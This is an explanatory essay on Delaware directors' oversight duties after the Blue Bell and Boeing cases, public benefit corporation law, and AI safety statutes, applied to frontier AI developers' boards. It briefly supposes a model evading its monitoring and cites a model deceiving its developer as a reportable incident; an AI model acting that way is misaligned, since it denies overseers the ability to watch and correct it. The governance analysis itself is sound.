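Directors of a Delaware company must make a genuine effort to learn about its most serious risks, a duty named after the 1996 case Caremark. They breach it if they fail to set up any system for reporting risks to the board, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore it. In either case, a court must find that they acted in bad faith, meaning they knew they were not doing their job and were not merely careless. Anthropic, OpenAI Group and Alphabet are Delaware companies, while Microsoft is incorporated in Washington and SpaceX in Texas, so those states' laws apply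 to them instead.

Stockholders bring these claims on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company. People injured by its products have to sue separately.

Delaware's Supreme Court applied the duty in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019) to Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak in 2015 that killed three people. According to the complaint, which the court had to accept as true at that stage, Blue Bell had five positive tests for listeria in 2013 and ten in 2014. Managers knew about the results, but the board's minutes from 2014 mention food safety only once, when an executive told directors that an outside sanitation audit had gone well. The board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss food safety and no rule about what managers had to report. It met four days before the first recall without discussing listeria.

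Blue Bell's directors argued that the company followed food safety rules, gave employees safety manuals and underwent government inspections. The court replied that these facts showed what managers did, not whether the board monitored them. It let the case proceed because the complaint suggested that the board had made no effort to do so. The court did not judge how well a reporting system worked. It noted that an earlier case against General Motors had failed, even though customers had died, because GM's board had a system for reporting risk.

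*In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021) reached a similar result after two 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing everyone on board. When Boeing's directors approved the plane in 2011, they worried about losing sales to Airbus. They asked about engines, schedules and contracts but, according to three people who were there, not about safety. Attendance was optional at the board's first call about the 2018 crash. The chief executive kept telling directors that the plane was safe, and they did not press him. Zurn allowed the claim against the directors to proceed on both grounds, that they had no reporting system and that they ignored the warning of the first crash. *Boeing* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2021) places the ruling in a series of cases in which independent directors faced possible personal liability after product-safety disasters.

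These rulings let claims go forward without deciding who was right. Boeing's case settled for $237.5m, according to JD Supra. Meta's directors and officers faced an $8bn claim over privacy, CLS Blue Sky Blog reports. It settled for $190m, about 2.4% of that amount, after the trial began in July 2025 (Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026)). According to Bloomberg Law's *Why Blue Bell Went to Trial Without D&O Coverage* (2026), insurers have paid for such settlements at many other companies, which weakens the deterrent for individual directors.

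Blue Bell's case went through a full trial, which ended in March 2026. One executive testified that the chief executive had stopped further testing in 2011 after finding possible contamination, and that the company sold the products anyway (Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Exec Says Then-CEO Rejected Testing* (2026)). The former chief executive testified that the company's leaders regularly reviewed inspection reports (Bloomberg Law's *Former Blue Bell CEO Defends Safety Practices* (2026)). Just after the trial, Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) predicted that the directors would very probably win because bad faith is so hard to prove.

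### What the cases would ask of an AI developer's board

As of May 2026, no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk, according to Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026) in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* argues that safety and control are plausibly "mission critical" for a company whose core product depends on AI that improves itself, as food safety was for Blue Bell. The same seems true of frontier developers, since their main product is the model and they themselves warn that it could cause a catastrophe.

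Zurn warned that the failings in these cases are not a checklist, but they give an AI board a good idea of what a court would look for.

| What Boeing's board lacked | What happened at Boeing | Equivalent at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| A committee responsible for safety | The board had five committees, none of them assigned airplane safety | A committee whose written duties include model safety |
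| Regular discussion | Safety was not a regular agenda item until after the second crash | Fixed dates for reviewing dangerous capabilities, even when no launch is near |
| Mandatory reports | The chief executive wrote to directors when he chose | A list of test results and incidents that managers must report |
| A route for staff concerns | The internal safety review group had no link to directors | Safety staff who can contact directors without going through executives |

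OpenAI's board would probably meet this standard because it has a Safety and Security Committee. However, OpenAI's executives decide which releases are major enough for a briefing, a weakness that resembles one at Boeing. When Zurn asked Boeing's lawyer for evidence that directors expected safety reports, the lawyer could point only to occasions when managers had decided that an issue deserved the board's attention.

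The duty may also be narrower than it seems. According to the law firm Sidley's blog (2026), the Court of Chancery explained in 2026 that oversight concerns a company's own compliance, not detecting misconduct by outsiders. If a terrorist used a model to make a weapon, directors could argue that the misconduct was an outsider's. Stockholders would have a stronger case if the board had never asked whether the company's own safeguards worked. After the 2020 cyberattack on the software company SolarWinds, the courts dismissed an oversight claim that did not show bad faith. Drawing on that case, Stanford Law School advises company lawyers to present AI safety to the board as a legal and safety obligation, because courts are reluctant to punish directors for misjudging a business risk.

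Executives also have a duty of oversight. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers must watch for problems in their own areas and report warning signs to the board. At an AI developer, this duty could apply to a chief technology officer or a responsible scaling officer who learned that a model had evaded its monitoring and did not tell the board.

In 2025 Delaware narrowed stockholders' right to inspect internal documents, which makes it harder for them to find out what a board knew. Before the change, stockholders in the Boeing case obtained more than 44,100 internal documents before filing their amended complaint. In a recent case under the new law, a stockholder got little more than a list of shareholdings, some board materials and financial statements (Sidley (2026)).

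Even at its strictest, the duty of oversight requires directors to inform themselves about risk more than it limits the risk they can accept. A board that studied a 1% chance of disaster and approved the launch anyway would probably have met the duty, while a board that approved a much safer model without asking about safety might not have. The main exception is illegal conduct, because directors who knowingly let the company break the law act in bad faith.

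Delaware law also supports directors who confront a chief executive. In April 2026 the Court of Chancery upheld the dismissal of the successful head of the supermarket chain Market Basket, who had resisted board oversight. The directors had heard that managers linked to him were organising a staff walkout. They suspended him, documented their concerns and consulted before dismissing him. Mondaq's *Board Authority Prevails Over Performance In CEO Removal* notes that directors may act on credible risks without waiting for harm. OpenAI's board also had the legal power to dismiss its chief executive in 2023, but it prepared less carefully.

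### Public benefit corporations

Anthropic and OpenAI Group are public benefit corporations, so Delaware law requires their directors to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. Directors meet this requirement if their decision is informed and disinterested, and if some person of sound judgement would approve it. They could therefore defend either a cautious delay or a fairly risky launch.

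The law protects directors most when their caution costs stockholders money. In July 2026 the Court of Chancery confirmed that directors of a public benefit corporation do not have to get the highest price when they sell control of it, according to Sidley's *Be Careful What You Bargain For*.

Members of the public cannot sue to enforce the balance, even if a model harms them. Only stockholders can, and they need at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth $2m if that is less. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, so an investor would need about 24,100 of them. Just before the listing, an investor would have needed the full 2%, worth $28bn at the $1.4tn valuation the company was seeking. A pension fund or a wealthy campaigner could now sue Anthropic for neglecting the public, but so could an investor who thought it was too cautious. At OpenAI, which is still private, only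 the largest investors could sue, although the company also answers to two attorneys general under its 2025 agreements.

### What AI laws require

To limit risk, a legislature or regulator can set the limit itself, as aviation regulators do, or require each company to set and follow its own. AI laws mostly take the second approach, under which companies are penalized mainly for exceeding the limits they chose.

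| Law | When it applies | What it requires on acceptable risk | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Under the code, the developer defines acceptable risk and proceeds only if it judges the risk acceptable | The European Commission's AI Office |
| California SB 53 | Since January 2026 | The developer publishes and follows a framework with capability thresholds | State officials, who receive incident reports and risk summaries |
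| New York RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | The developer publishes a safety framework | State officials, who receive incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Similar to California and New York | Independent auditors, every year from 2028 |

The European code goes furthest. For each serious risk, a developer that signs it must define measurable levels of risk, explain which are acceptable and why, and allow a safety margin. If a risk is unacceptable, the developer must reduce it before going ahead. It must also assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently checking risks, and give the people responsible enough money, information and computing power. The code describes a healthy risk culture as one in which leaders set an example, incentives discourage excessive risk-taking, and staff can raise concerns without retaliation.

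Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. But the AI Act requires every developer of the most capable models sold in Europe to assess and reduce serious risks, whether or not it has signed. The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. European officials can therefore reject a developer's judgement about acceptable risk, even though the law sets no numerical limit.

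SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500m. Their frameworks must explain how they define dangerous capabilities, decide whether safeguards are adequate and ensure staff follow the process. These larger developers must also send California summaries of the catastrophic risk from using models internally. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Stanford Law School notes that such incidents can include a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

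New York has already opened registration for developers, The Paypers reports. The bill its legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped the ban. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill with a similar ban. Illinois's law, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

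The American fines are tiny for companies of this size. California can fine a developer up to $1m per violation, and New York up to $1m for a first violation. OpenAI, with annualised revenue of about $50bn, takes in $1m in less than 11 minutes. The EU's maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15m if that is higher. For OpenAI this would be about $1.5bn, which is enough to affect a launch decision.

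The state laws may influence directors more than their fines suggest, because they can make following company policy part of the directors' legal duties. California requires a large developer to follow its published framework. A board that knowingly approved a launch in breach of the framework would therefore be approving illegal conduct, and stockholders could use that as evidence of bad faith.

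This also gives companies a reason to write vague policies, because a promise to avoid "significant" risk is much harder to break than a numerical limit. SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk and makes companies explain important changes to their frameworks, but it does not require them to set one. Legislators could reduce the problem by requiring every developer to state its risk tolerance in the same form.

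### Making risk appetite checkable

Many proposals for stronger oversight are older than these laws. In 2023 Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed experts from AI developers, universities and civil society for *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*. Of the 92 people invited, 51 answered. On average, respondents agreed with all 50 proposed practices, which included appointing a chief risk officer and setting up internal audit. About 98% supported risk assessments before deployment, tests for dangerous capabilities, outside audits of models, restrictions on use and red-teaming. The survey does not show which practices respondents would have chosen if a company could adopt only a few.

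A published statement of risk appetite would let outsiders compare a company's decisions with its stated limit. Aviation uses numerical limits and has an excellent safety record, although much of that is due to certification and accident investigation. A numerical limit can still fail, as it did at Boeing. Engineers found that a fault in the 737 MAX's new software could be catastrophic if a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond, but they assumed that pilots would take four and concluded that a dangerous failure was almost inconceivable. An AI developer could meet its limit on paper in the same way, so it should publish its main assumptions along with the number.

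A chief risk officer could test those assumptions, and banks with powerful risk officers did somewhat better in the financial crisis. The usual proposal is for the officer to report to the board as well as the chief executive, but this doesn't help if the officer is looking at the wrong risks. Boeing's chief compliance officer reported to both the chief executive and the board's audit committee. Her update to the committee in December 2018, less than two months after the first crash, did not list product safety among the company's compliance risks. An AI developer's board should therefore specify which dangers the officer must cover, and itself control the officer's appointment and dismissal.

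*Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (Schuett, 2023) argues that internal auditors could find weak practices, give directors a more accurate picture of risk and receive reports from whistleblowers. *Does Internal Audit Function Quality Deter Management Misconduct?* (Ege, 2015) offers some evidence from other industries. It found less misconduct at companies with better internal audit, though good management may explain both. Schuett warns that audit slows work down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on auditors who can recognise a bad practice. Few people can currently do that for frontier AI. The scope of an audit also matters, since Boeing's internal auditors wrote a plan every year but concentrated on production and financial risks.

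Outside auditors are less dependent on management, but companies usually choose and pay them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested the effect of this arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), an experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the normal system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was usually higher. The researchers assigned some auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and spot-checked their work. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. Illinois could get much more from its audits by using similar rules.

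AI auditors would also need a standard to audit against. Ziosi and colleagues note that general risk management standards define risk by its effect on an organisation's objectives, while safety standards define it by harm to people. A developer could pass an audit against a general risk management standard by protecting its revenue and reputation. Most existing AI standards are also for narrower systems. Until better ones exist, auditors may mostly check whether a company has the right documents and committees, which would encourage box-ticking. Blue Bell's directors heard that an outside audit went well in the same year that ten tests found listeria.

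Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied frauds at large American companies and found that employees brought 17% of the cases to light and auditors 10%. Most of the employees who were named lost their jobs or had their responsibilities changed. SB 53 protects staff who report catastrophic risks and requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for concerns. Developers must share these reports with directors at least every quarter, whereas Boeing's safety review group had no such duty to report to directors.

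The main weakness of these protections is that many cover only employees whose work involves managing critical safety risks, so a product engineer who happened to see a dangerous test result might not qualify. Wider protection would bring more false alarms and a greater risk of leaked secrets, but a confidential channel to the board or a regulator would limit both. An empty quarterly report could mean that staff are afraid to speak up, which is another reason for anonymous surveys. The European code treats such surveys as one sign of a healthy risk culture.
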